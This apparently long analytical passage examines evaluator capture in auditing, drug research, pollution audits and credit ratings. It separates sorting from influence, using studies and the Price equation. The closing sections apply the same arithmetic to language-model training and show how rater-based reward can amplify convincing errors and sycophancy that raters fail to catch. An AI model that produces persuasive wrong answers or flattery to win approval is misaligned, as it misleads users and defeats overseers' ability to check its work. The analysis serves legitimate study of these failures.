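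Research on accounting estimates also suggests that companies look for auditors who are already lenient. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, a summary published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, describes a study of estimates such as the useful life of a machine or the size of a reserve. Managers have a lot of discretion over these estimates, and the study found that they used it to raise reported profits more often after a change of auditor. Companies were also more likely to move to auditors whose clients tended to raise profits this way. Those that did so after a switch were more likely to restate their profits downwards later. Well-meaning managers and auditors can disagree about estimates, as the summary notes, but honest disagreement alone would not obviously lead to more downward restatements.

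### Switching offices and partners

The evidence for honest disagreement is stronger when companies switch between offices of the same audit firm. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, studied these switches in the United States from 2000 to 2017. Companies avoided going-concern warnings by changing offices, but this was more common among those with a low risk of bankruptcy. Successful shoppers tended to choose offices that issued few warnings to companies that then survived, and their later accounts were of higher quality than those of unsuccessful shoppers. The researchers conclude that most of these companies wanted a better-informed opinion. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a pretty picture or an accurate one* adds that clients tended to move to larger offices with relevant expertise.

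The companies' low bankruptcy risk and better later accounts are more convincing evidence that an office is well informed than a low rate of false alarms. An office could avoid every false alarm by never issuing a warning, but it would then miss every failure. A merely lenient office would have no obvious reason to attract sound clients or improve their accounts.

Researchers can compare individual audit partners in China because the partners in charge of an audit must sign the report. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) used 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012 to study companies that stayed with their audit firm but got a new partner. It applied Lennox's method and found that companies successfully shopped for partners. Companies were more likely to succeed if they were economically important to the audit firm, and less likely if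 the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. The successful companies had lower-quality earnings.

The researchers then compared the partners' records and found that when a company's opinion had improved after the change, the incoming partner was generally more inclined to give clean opinions than the outgoing one. This is some of the most direct evidence that companies can get better verdicts through a change of evaluator, even if each evaluator's standards stay the same. It does not rule out pressure on the new partner. Because the audit firm assigns the partners, a lenient replacement may also reflect the firm's wish to keep the client, in addition to the client's own wishes.

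The Chinese result may not apply everywhere. In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found that Spanish companies successfully shopped between audit firms, but found no evidence that they shopped between partners. Chen and colleagues chose China partly because its audit firms competed fiercely, faced little risk of lawsuits and often had weak quality controls. Where audit firms hold their partners to similar standards, clients have less to gain by changing partners.

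### What happened when the rules changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took the choice of auditor away from managers and created the PCAOB, which should have made opinion shopping harder. The 2019 study, which covers a longer period than the 2016 article by Choi and colleagues, found that shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006 and then returned to its earlier level, according to the American Accounting Association. The 2016 article found less shopping in 2004 and 2005 than in 2001, but its comparison ended before shopping rose again.

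Companies may have behaved better for a few years, but stricter auditing could have produced the same dip. Desai and colleagues cite research showing that the share of bankrupt companies that had received a going-concern warning rose from 40 to 70 per cent after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. If nearly all auditors become stricter, companies will find it harder to get a lenient one, however much they want one.

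South Korea went further and at times required companies to keep or replace their auditor. Listed companies had to keep an auditor for three years at a time, and from 2006 they also had to replace an audit firm after six years. The government later dropped the six-year rule. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) uses data from 2000 to 2009 to examine whether companies could benefit from these rules. It uses companies that were free to choose to estimate whether keeping or replacing its auditor would give each company the lower risk of an unfavourable opinion. If the law required the lower-risk choice, the study calls the company a "disguised" opinion shopper.

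Disguised shoppers that had to keep their auditors received more favourable opinions, had larger discretionary accruals and reported more accounting irregularities. They were also more likely to keep the same auditor once the obligation ended, which the study interprets as a reward for leniency. It found no such benefit for companies that had to change auditors. By contrast, other Korean research that it cites found that compulsory retention reduced opinion shopping and compulsory rotation increased it.

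Korean companies could choose their auditor at the start of each three-year period, so some may have picked a lenient one before they were obliged to keep it. "Shopping" is still an odd word for a company that is obeying the law, and according to the study, not every such match is opportunistic. A company might also keep an auditor because it was satisfied with the work. The results suggest that restricting when companies can switch doesn't necessarily protect audit quality.

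### Restatements after a change of auditor

The latest American figures aren't evidence of shopping, though they are easily mistaken for it. PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), a staff paper published in October, covers serious restatements from 2005 to 2024, in which a company announces that investors should no longer rely on accounts it has already published. On average, 29 per cent of the companies that made such an announcement had changed auditors in the year before, compared with an average of 11 per cent a year among all companies. The rate for all companies was nearly 13 per cent in 2024, according to *Changing Auditors?* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net.

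About 3 per cent of companies make a serious restatement each year. These averages imply that roughly 8 per cent of companies that change auditors make one within a year of the change, compared with about 2.4 per cent of other companies.

This might mean that companies switch to lenient auditors, who then let errors through, or that new auditors find mistakes in old figures that their predecessors missed. The second explanation is quite plausible because a restatement within a year of the change will often concern accounts that the previous auditor approved, and in those cases the new auditor may be the stricter one. Trouble inside a company could also cause both a restatement and a quarrel with its auditor. The PCAOB staff do not say which explanation is right. Their figures would also miss a case like Perma-Fix, which withdrew its accounts before it changed auditors.

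### Evidence of what companies want

The timing of dismissals is better evidence of intent. Lennox found that dismissals which fit the pattern of opinion shopping came later in the reporting period than other dismissals. A company that waits has a better idea of what its auditor will say, and gives the next auditor less time to find problems. It may also have needed the time to find a compliant replacement. Newton and colleagues found similar timing for opinions on internal controls, especially where auditors competed strongly for clients. Late dismissals could also follow honest disagreements, since auditors tend to reach their conclusions late in the year. But a company that only wanted a lower fee seems to have little reason to wait so long.

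Some directors also seem to have objected. When a US company dismisses its auditor, it must disclose whether its audit committee recommended or approved the decision. Lennox found that committees were more likely to disapprove of dismissals that looked like opinion shopping. Lennox partly inferred disapproval from filings that mentioned no approval. Such filings may only mean that the committee was not involved, so Lennox used the number of committee meetings to help distinguish disapproval from lack of involvement. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that disapproved. They may have resigned to avoid being associated with the decision, or managers may have removed them. Either would suggest that not everyone saw the dismissal as routine.

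The motive is on record in a few cases. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen, questioned some of Enron's accounting. Andersen removed him from the company's audit under pressure from Enron's managers, as Chen and colleagues recount. Statistics on thousands of companies can't establish a motive this clearly, and some companies that look for a more favourable auditor probably believe they deserve one.

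The evidence therefore supports only part of the account in which an evaluator is captured without anyone intending it. Auditors can be lenient without meaning to be, but companies often deliberately look for a lenient auditor.

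## Replacing strict evaluators versus changing how evaluators judge

A company can get a more lenient audit by changing its auditor, or because its present auditor starts to judge differently. The difference is one between sorting and influence. Sorting is a change in which evaluators remain, while each one keeps its own standards. Influence is a change in how a given evaluator judges, whether or not the evaluator notices it. (Sorting can also act on the things under evaluation, as when training makes some of a language model's answers more common and others rarer.)

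Sorting and influence can produce the same totals. Suppose ten auditors have ten troubled clients each. Five strict auditors issue warnings for 80 per cent of their troubled clients and five lenient ones for 60 per cent, so 70 of the 100 companies receive a warning. If half of the strict auditors' clients move to the lenient auditors, the number of warnings falls to 65, although no auditor judges differently. The number would also fall to 65 if every client stayed and every auditor became five percentage points less likely to warn.

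To distinguish sorting from influence, researchers have to follow the same auditor across clients or payment rules. If there is only sorting, strict auditors still warn 80 per cent of comparable clients, however few such auditors remain. If there is influence, the same auditor's warning rate depends on who the client is or who pays.

In the selection-only account, capture comes from differences in which evaluators stay and which leave, and nobody needs to intend to mislead or corrupt them. But whether capture happens through selection or influence doesn't determine whether anyone intended it, because a company can deliberately select which evaluators stay, and an evaluator can be influenced without anybody knowing.

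### Drug companies and heart research

The purest example of sorting comes from medicine. In the 1970s, some cardiologists began to think that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, would prevent heart attacks. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this idea became the consensus, even though the researcher who first proposed it had been cautious.

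That researcher was Bernard Lown of Harvard. In 1979 he warned that the common drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse, and he thought most patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic about the drugs and judged them by whether they suppressed arrhythmias, a surrogate measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. A trial that measured suppression took days or weeks, while one that counted deaths took years and cost far more.

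Drug companies looking for academic partners went to Morganroth and Winkle. The companies held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths was unreasonably expensive, and another that Lown's system for grading patients was unsuitable for research. Researchers who disagreed attended but did not get to present. Researchers with company money published a great deal, and went on to write textbooks, organise symposia and sit on FDA panels. During the 1980s the surrogate measure became the default, even among researchers without industry funding.

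In 1989 a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported that the drugs did not prevent heart attacks and greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner think that the companies did not need to corrupt anyone. In 1986, Morganroth recommended much the same methods as he had in 1978, before he worked with the industry, and many industry-funded researchers helped to lead the trial that exposed the drugs' danger. Winkle, by contrast, began to test the drugs more rigorously after he found signs of deadly side effects, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

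This is fairly good evidence of sorting, but it doesn't rule out influence. Morganroth may have kept his views out of sincere conviction, or the funding may have kept him from developing doubts like Winkle's. Other researchers could also see what had happened to Winkle. To separate the two, we would need to know what Morganroth would have thought in 1986 without the money.

### A model in which nobody's judgement bends

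Holman and Bruner used a computer model to exclude this possibility. In it, 20 researchers choose between two actions. Action A, which stands for no treatment, succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and action B, the drug, succeeds 45 per cent. In each round the researchers test whichever action they think is better, share their results, and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. They ignore who funds them.

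Holman and Bruner added three things to an earlier model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman:

- Researchers differ in output. Each one starts with between 50 and 100 trials per round.
- Researchers differ in method. Each one's success rates with A and B vary around the true figures, because people may measure success in different ways.
- Researchers come and go. In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that one leaves, and the newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher. The chance of copying a particular researcher is that person's share of all the trials.

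A company then funds every researcher whose method gives the drug a success rate above a threshold, such as 48 per cent. Those researchers can run more trials, which gives them more weight in the shared evidence and more influence over newcomers.

If the success rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 27 per cent of researchers, or five or six out of 20, would pass the threshold. If five pass, with an average output of 75 trials, then without funding they run 25 per cent of all trials. If funding gives each of them 20 extra trials, they run about 30 per cent, and if it gives each of them 100, they run about 44 per cent. They also train newcomers in the same proportions, so their methods spread.

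In the simulations, funding made the community less likely to settle on the better action, and more funding did more damage. Funding had no effect when all the researchers used the same method, because nobody's results favoured the drug enough to pass the threshold. Diversity of method did some harm even without a company, because some methods made the drug look better than no treatment, but the company could also exploit that diversity.

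Public funding can make things worse. Holman and Bruner added an independent agency that supported any researcher who ran more than 75 trials per round. A researcher with 60 trials would not qualify, but if the company funded 20 more, the agency would add its own support. The agency improved matters only if it ignored the trials the company paid for. That may be difficult in practice, since agencies usually look at everything an applicant has published. Many of the industry-funded researchers in the antiarrhythmic case also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

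Holman and Bruner's model shows that sorting alone can mislead a community of honest researchers. Because they designed the model to exclude influence, it does not establish that sorting alone was enough in the 1980s.

The drug company example also has a deliberate actor. The researchers do not want to favour anyone, but the company looks for methods that favour its drug and pays for more research that uses them. The company might believe that the drug works, and so not intend to mislead anybody, but it still chooses researchers for their likely results.

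### A funder that learns by trial and error

Holman and Bruner's company also knows each researcher's success rate, which no real company could. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, tested whether the effect survives without this knowledge. Their company uses a simple kind of reinforcement learning, the family of methods also used to train language models on ratings. It keeps a running score for funding or not funding each of 100 scientists. When a funded scientist's result suits the company, the company becomes more likely to fund that scientist again, and otherwise less likely. It makes half of its choices at random so that it doesn't commit too early to someone who was merely lucky.

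Over 400 rounds, the company still disrupted the scientists' consensus, and when their methods differed widely, it could bring them to the wrong conclusion. Each scientist's method stayed fixed, so the effect again came from sorting. When a second funder picked scientists at random, the scientists' methods had to differ more before the company could mislead them.

The follow-up removes only part of the intent. The company just has to repeat choices that worked, without knowing why a scientist's results are favourable or representing what anyone believes. But the programmers still gave it the goal of getting results that suited it. Similarly, a company that keeps any auditor who gives it a clean report and drops any who doesn't could end up with a lenient auditor without ever thinking about auditors' standards.

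Reviews that pool many medical trials find that industry-sponsored studies are more likely to favour the sponsor, yet score at least as well as independent studies on standard quality checks. Sorting would help explain this pattern. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto conclude that fraud is not the main cause, but they also list choices by sponsors and scientists that such checks can miss, such as comparing a drug with the wrong dose of a rival or leaving bad results unpublished. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that sorting and selective publicity work well together, since a company can first fund researchers whose methods suit it and then publicise only the best of their results.

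*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the idea to research on technology companies. It also mentions that reviews by researchers with soda industry funding are much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity. As with the drug trials, we can't tell from this comparison whether the money changed anyone's mind, because it doesn't follow the same researchers with and without funding.

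### Bias that evaluators do not notice

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein proposed in 1997 that auditors can favour clients without noticing, an idea that later became part of a broader theory. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the gradual build-up of pressures that slant professionals' conclusions without their noticing "moral seduction". In this account, people look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want and examine contrary evidence more critically. They also accept someone else's biased proposal more easily than they make one themselves, and auditors mostly approve or reject accounts that the client has prepared.

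Small concessions can also lead to larger ones. In the first year, an auditor approves a barely acceptable accounting practice. The next year, the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will correct it. By the fourth, the two are hiding what they have done. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that this partly explains how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. If they are right, unconscious bias can turn into deliberate deception, and an investigator arriving in the fourth year would find intent that was not there at the start.

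Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested part of this theory in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. In the first of three experiments, 139 auditors from a large American firm read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the second.

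The auditors had been assigned to these roles at random, so sorting can't explain the difference. But the difference is modest, and no real client or fee was at stake. The auditors were probably also on their guard, because the consent form included the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed. It made no difference whether the auditors first judged the company's figures or first worked out their own, so the experiment didn't support the idea that approving someone else's figures is especially risky.

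The second experiment tested whether people believe their own biased judgements. It used 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information about a company that was for sale. The advisers first gave their clients a public opinion of its value. They then gave the experimenters a private estimate. They earned a $3 bonus if this estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million.

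Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their roles had affected them, but their guesses about the size of the effect accounted for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

Some advisers received a fixed fee, some were paid according to the sale price, and some could earn future business from their clients. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. In a third experiment, in which every adviser received a fixed fee, the gap was $5.2 million, and it did not depend significantly on whether the advisers had met their clients. Taking a side seems to have been enough to bias them, which suggests that paying auditors differently would not remove all of the bias. But the sums in the experiments were tiny compared with an audit fee, and the advisers, unlike auditors,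 were supposed to take sides at first.

The evidence from real audits is less clear. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues admit there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse, and refer readers to a review by Nelson (2005). They also call research on whether consulting fees bias auditors controversial. Their own case rests mainly on laboratory studies of judgement, so it provides stronger evidence that unconscious bias can occur than of how much occurs in practice.

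### The threat of dismissal

An auditor who expects to lose a client over a warning may decide not to give it. The client then has no reason to leave, so the threat of leaving has worked without a switch. Researchers who look only at changes of auditor would miss this. Lennox's method for detecting opinion shopping would miss it too, because its estimate of the risk of a warning from the current auditor already includes any leniency the auditor shows to keep the client.

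In Choi and colleagues' American data, companies were about ten percentage points more likely to change auditors after a warning than after a clean report. If the warnings caused the whole difference, warning a client worth $500,000 in future profit would cost the auditor roughly $50,000 on average. The incentive to withhold a warning is probably smaller than that, because troubled companies have other reasons to change auditors and because an auditor that gives no warning risks a lawsuit if the company fails.

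Economic theory also suggests that a long relationship does not prove that an auditor is independent, and that a company that dismisses its auditor may have nothing to hide. *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement* (Dye, 1991) models a company and an auditor that may know different things. If they have the same information, and the accounts can communicate it, the company generally never replaces the auditor. If the company knows more, it is most likely to replace the auditor when its own information is good and the auditor's is bad. *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*, which models dismissals after an adverse opinion, similarly concludes that a change of auditor can be good for investors.

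### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A field experiment in India comes close to the ideal test because some audit firms worked under two sets of rules at the same time. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to have their emissions audited every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, and the report goes to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that tried another system in 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

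Roughly half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers'.

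Under the old system, many reports were fictitious. An audit cost an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than the likely cost of taking the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

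The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. About six months after the last audits, pollution from the plants under the new system was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than pollution from the other plants. Almost all of this improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

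The new system could have worked by attracting more honest audit firms. To check this, Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did so in the second. The table shows how reports under the new system differed from those under the old one.

| Measure | All audit firms | The same firm under both systems |
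|---|---|---|
| Share of readings reported as within the limit | 15 points lower | 18 points lower |
| Reported pollution | 0.10 standard deviations higher | 0.13 standard deviations higher |
| Reported pollution minus the engineers' reading | 0.21 standard deviations higher | 0.15 standard deviations higher |

The same firms reported more violations when the plants did not choose or pay them, which shows influence. On the first two measures, the effect is at least as large within firms as overall, so sorting seems to have contributed little. The third measure is the most direct because it accounts for how much the plants really polluted, but it is less conclusive because the engineers' readings covered far fewer cases. A difference as large as 0.15 would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time if the firms did not report differently. The first two measures would understate how much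 the auditors had changed if plants under the new system were already becoming cleaner.

Sorting could still have happened inside the firms. Some employed several audit teams and might have sent their more careful auditors to the plants where engineers would check their work. Duflo and colleagues compared firms, not individual auditors, so their results do not exclude this.

We also can't tell from the experiment how much damage was due to plants choosing their own auditors. All four changes were made together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison between years was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues expect that higher pay would have done little without the checks, because auditors could simply have kept the money.

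The experiment is strong evidence of influence but little evidence that the influence was unconscious. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample presumably knows the reading is made up. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

### Rating shopping and rating catering

Credit ratings offer a second test, because economists have separate names for sorting and influence in this market. Rating shopping happens when the seller of a bond asks several agencies for ratings and uses only the most favourable, while each agency keeps its standards. Rating catering happens when an agency relaxes its standards to win or keep the seller's business.

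*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) studied collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank creates a CDO by pooling many loans or bonds and dividing the income into slices. The safest slice gets paid first and usually has the top rating, AAA. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave this rating to enormous amounts of debt that failed in the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

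If sellers only shopped for ratings, a CDO with two AAA ratings should be safer than a CDO with one, because a single rating may mean that a second agency refused. Investors seem to have reasoned this way, since they demanded a slightly higher return on CDOs with one rating. But among 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, those rated by both agencies did worse. After allowing for year, type and the return investors had demanded, Griffin and colleagues found that CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies had less than half the odds of a formal default.

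This counts against shopping as the whole explanation, but only about 11 per cent of the CDOs had a single rating, and those may have been unusual. Griffin and colleagues mention that sellers may have sought two ratings for their weaker deals.

More detailed data on 716 CDOs provide better evidence of catering. Each agency had published rules for estimating how likely the loans were to default, both individually and together. These rules often gave quite different answers for the same CDO, and the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30 per cent on average. Yet across the wider sample, when both agencies rated a slice and at least one gave it AAA, the ratings matched for 96 per cent of the money involved.

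The agencies reached this agreement partly by departing from their own models. When Moody's model allowed an AAA slice 10 per cent larger than S&P's model did, S&P typically allowed a slice 7 per cent larger than its own model justified. When S&P's model allowed the larger slice by the same margin, Moody's went 3.5 per cent above its own model. Comparing an agency's decision with its own model is close to following one evaluator across clients, because the model shows how the agency would have judged the CDO by its usual standards.

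The CDOs with the largest upward adjustments later suffered larger downgrades, which suggests that the original models had been more accurate. If the agencies had departed from their models for good reasons, such as knowing something the models left out, those CDOs should have held up well.

Griffin and colleagues also quote testimony about motives that two former Moody's managers gave to the official inquiry into the crisis. Gary Witt said that banks were "more than willing" to threaten to drop an agency. Eric Kolchinsky recalled that he had been able to refuse only one especially doubtful deal, and that the banker got the ratings elsewhere. Kolchinsky's refusal led to shopping, while an agency that gave in to the kind of threat Witt described would be catering. That threat is believable only because sellers can shop, as Griffin and colleagues acknowledge when they write that catering is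 "not entirely distinct from rating shopping".

Other studies find more evidence of shopping. *Credit Rating Crisis 2009*, by Benmelech and Dlugosz, found that slices with one rating were more likely to be downgraded than slices with several, as expected if sellers shopped. But more than 80 per cent of the slices had two or three ratings, which limits how much of the disaster shopping could explain. Griffin and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to the data in a related study by Benmelech and Dlugosz. Those data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, and covered the bonds inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves.

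The balance may have changed since the crisis. In 2013 the European Union began to require at least two published ratings for products of this kind. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior* (Karimov, Kara and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,469 slices of debt issued in Europe between 1998 and 2018. Before the reforms, investors treated identical ratings from different agencies as a warning sign and demanded a higher return. Afterwards they stopped, though signs of shopping remained. These results reflect what investors suspected, which is not always what agencies did. Karimov and colleagues also leave open whether the new rules or the shock of the crisis caused the change.

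### How much sorting alone can explain

Nobody has measured what share of evaluator capture is due to sorting, and the share probably varies widely between fields. Sorting alone could most plausibly explain capture where many evaluators differ from one another and rarely change their methods. Medical researchers fit fairly well, since they may spend a career on one way of measuring a drug's effects. The audit partners in the Chinese study also fit, because companies got better opinions from partners who were already more inclined to give them.

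Sorting explains credit ratings poorly. Moody's and S&P dominated the market for CDOs, so sellers had few agencies to choose from, and much of the leniency had to come from within the agencies. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but those firms could easily change their reports. In both markets the evidence points more to influence than to sorting, and much of that influence appears to have been conscious.

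Sorting may still have determined which firms were there to be influenced. If factories in Gujarat had been dropping honest auditors since 1996, the firms left by 2009 would have been those willing to write whatever the client wanted. Such firms would falsify reports when the factory paid them and report accurately when someone else paid for accuracy, which is how firms behaved in the experiment. Comparing the same firm's reports under the two systems would reveal the influence but not the earlier sorting.

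Selection alone could therefore explain capture in theory, and it may explain most of what happened in a case like the antiarrhythmic drugs. It is probably the smaller part of the explanation for auditors and rating agencies that depend on repeat business. Clients' freedom to leave influences these evaluators even when few clients do, because the evaluators can see that being strict would lose them business.

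## How selection favours leniency, and how far gradient descent fits

Sorting and influence can act on the same auditors in the same year, so we need a way to measure how much each contributes. Evolutionary biologists use the Price equation, which George Price devised around 1970 to separate the effect of natural selection from all other causes of change in a population. He intended it to apply to every kind of selection, not only to selection of genes.

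### The Price equation

Suppose we group the clients in a market by the type of auditor they have. Each type has a trait *z*, such as the share of troubled clients it warns, and a retention rate *w*, the share of clients it keeps for another year. The average of the trait can change because some types gain clients at the expense of others, or because auditors change their own habits. The Price equation adds the two effects:

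change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

W is the average retention rate, and Δz is the change in a type's own trait. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative if auditors that issue many warnings tend to keep fewer clients. E is the average over the whole market, so the last term is the average change in the trait, weighted towards auditors that keep more of their clients.

The covariance term measures sorting. If every auditor sticks to its own standards, Δz is zero and all the change comes from sorting. The other term measures influence, and it accounts for all the change if every type of auditor keeps the same share of its clients. Neither term depends on intent. A client that leaves over fees lowers *w* as much as one that leaves to find a more pliable auditor, and an auditor that knowingly gives in to a client can change *z* as much as one that never notices its own bias.

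The equation is true of any population because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. Critics have therefore dismissed it as a tautology. One group compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is a tautology but argues that such an equation can still be useful, because it separates the change caused by selection from all other change.

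Audit data will always fit the equation, so the fit is not evidence for the selection-only account. We learn something only by measuring the size of the two terms. The equation also covers only a single step, as Frank notes, so a ten-year forecast needs further assumptions about how auditors and clients will behave.

### Strict and lenient auditors over ten years

Suppose strict auditors warn 40 per cent of their distressed clients and lenient auditors warn 10 per cent. Half of the warned clients leave within a year, and so do 10 per cent of the others. The two types then keep these shares of their clients:

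strict: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74

lenient: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86

If each type starts with half of the market, average retention is 0.80. We can assume that companies that leave choose a new auditor of either type in proportion to the clients each type has kept, without looking for leniency. After one year the lenient auditors have 0.5 × 0.86 / 0.80 = 53.75 per cent of the clients.

The average warning rate falls from 25 per cent to about 23.9 per cent. The Price equation gives the same fall of about 1.1 percentage points when the covariance, −0.009, is divided by 0.80. Each further year multiplies the ratio of lenient to strict by 0.86 / 0.74, or about 1.16. After ten years the lenient auditors have about 82 per cent of the clients and the average warning rate is about 15 per cent, although no auditor has changed its standards and no client has looked for a lenient one.

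The result depends a good deal on how departing companies choose their next auditor. If they were equally likely to pick either type, the lenient share would rise only to 65 per cent and stay there, because at that point both types would lose equal numbers of clients each year. Sorting can drive strict auditors out altogether only if auditors who gain clients become more likely to attract others. It also has no effect unless auditors differ, just as the company in Holman and Bruner's model had no effect when all researchers used the same method. Sorting cannot push the average warning rate below 10 per cent, because no auditor in the example has a lower rate.

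The invented clients also switch auditors much more readily than real ones. In the American data of Choi and colleagues, 17 per cent of clients switch after a warning and 7 per cent after a clean report. At those rates, strict auditors would keep 89 per cent of their clients each year and lenient ones 92 per cent. The lenient share would be only 58 per cent after ten years and would take about 45 years to reach 82 per cent. Sorting this simple seems too slow to transform an audit market unless companies also choose their new auditors for leniency.

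Influence can work faster than sorting. If the strict auditors in the original example responded to their losses by warning 35 per cent of clients instead of 40, the average warning rate would fall by another 2.3 points in the first year, about twice the effect of sorting.

### The same arithmetic for a model's answers

We can treat a language model's possible answers to a prompt as a population too, with probabilities in place of market shares. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting point is a number *b* multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the policy that strikes the best balance between score and penalty:

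new probability = old probability × exp(score / b) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. A smaller *b* means a weaker penalty, so high-scoring answers gain more probability. Without a penalty, the best policy would produce only the answer with the highest score. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly.

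The auditors' market shares follow the same formula. The ratio of lenient to strict auditors' market share is multiplied by a fixed factor every year, just as the formula multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by exp(difference in score / *b*). Lowering *b* is therefore like letting the audit market run for more years.

Suppose a model's answers to a difficult question are correct, plainly wrong, or wrong but convincing. The score is the chance that a rater approves, and *b* is 0.2.

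| Kind of answer | Share before training | Chance of approval | exp(score / b) | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 0.8 | 54.6 | 53% |
| Plainly wrong | 40% | 0.2 | 2.7 | 3% |
| Convincingly wrong | 20% | 0.9 | 90.0 | 44% |

Training raises accuracy from 40 to 53 per cent and average approval from 58 to 83 per cent. In a sense it has worked, because the model is wrong less often. But the share of errors that are convincing rises from a third to 94 per cent, so the rater will rarely notice when the model is wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy or approval would conclude that training had worked and would miss this change.

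The gap between approval and accuracy has also grown, from 18 to 29 percentage points. If the change lasts, this is corrector capture, even though the rater has not changed.

Accuracy peaks at about 55 per cent, when the penalty *b* is about 0.28, and declines as the penalty weakens further. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) gives a rule under which a rare answer overtakes a common one when its lead in score, divided by *b*, exceeds the logarithm of the initial ratio between them. Correct answers start out twice as common as convincing errors and score 0.1 less, so the errors overtake them once *b* drops below about 0.14. When *b* is 0.05, only 21 per cent of answers are correct, though approval is higher than at any larger *b*. A rater with one fixed weakness is enough to produce this rise and fall in accuracy, which is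 the pattern Goodhart's law describes.

The decline depends on the assumption that raters approve of convincing errors more often than correct answers. If they approved of convincing errors 70 per cent of the time instead of 90, accuracy would reach 74 per cent at the same *b* and keep rising as the penalty weakened. Convincing errors would still make up about 86 per cent of the remaining errors, because they would still be much harder for raters to spot than plain ones.

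### How often the scores favour agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a result about training on ratings that has the same form as the sorting term of the Price equation. Under the reweighting formula, the change in how common a behaviour is equals its covariance with the weight exp(score / b), divided by the average weight. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when sycophantic answers have a higher average weight than other answers. If the model hardly ever agrees with a user's mistake to begin with, training has little variation to act on and the effect nearly disappears.

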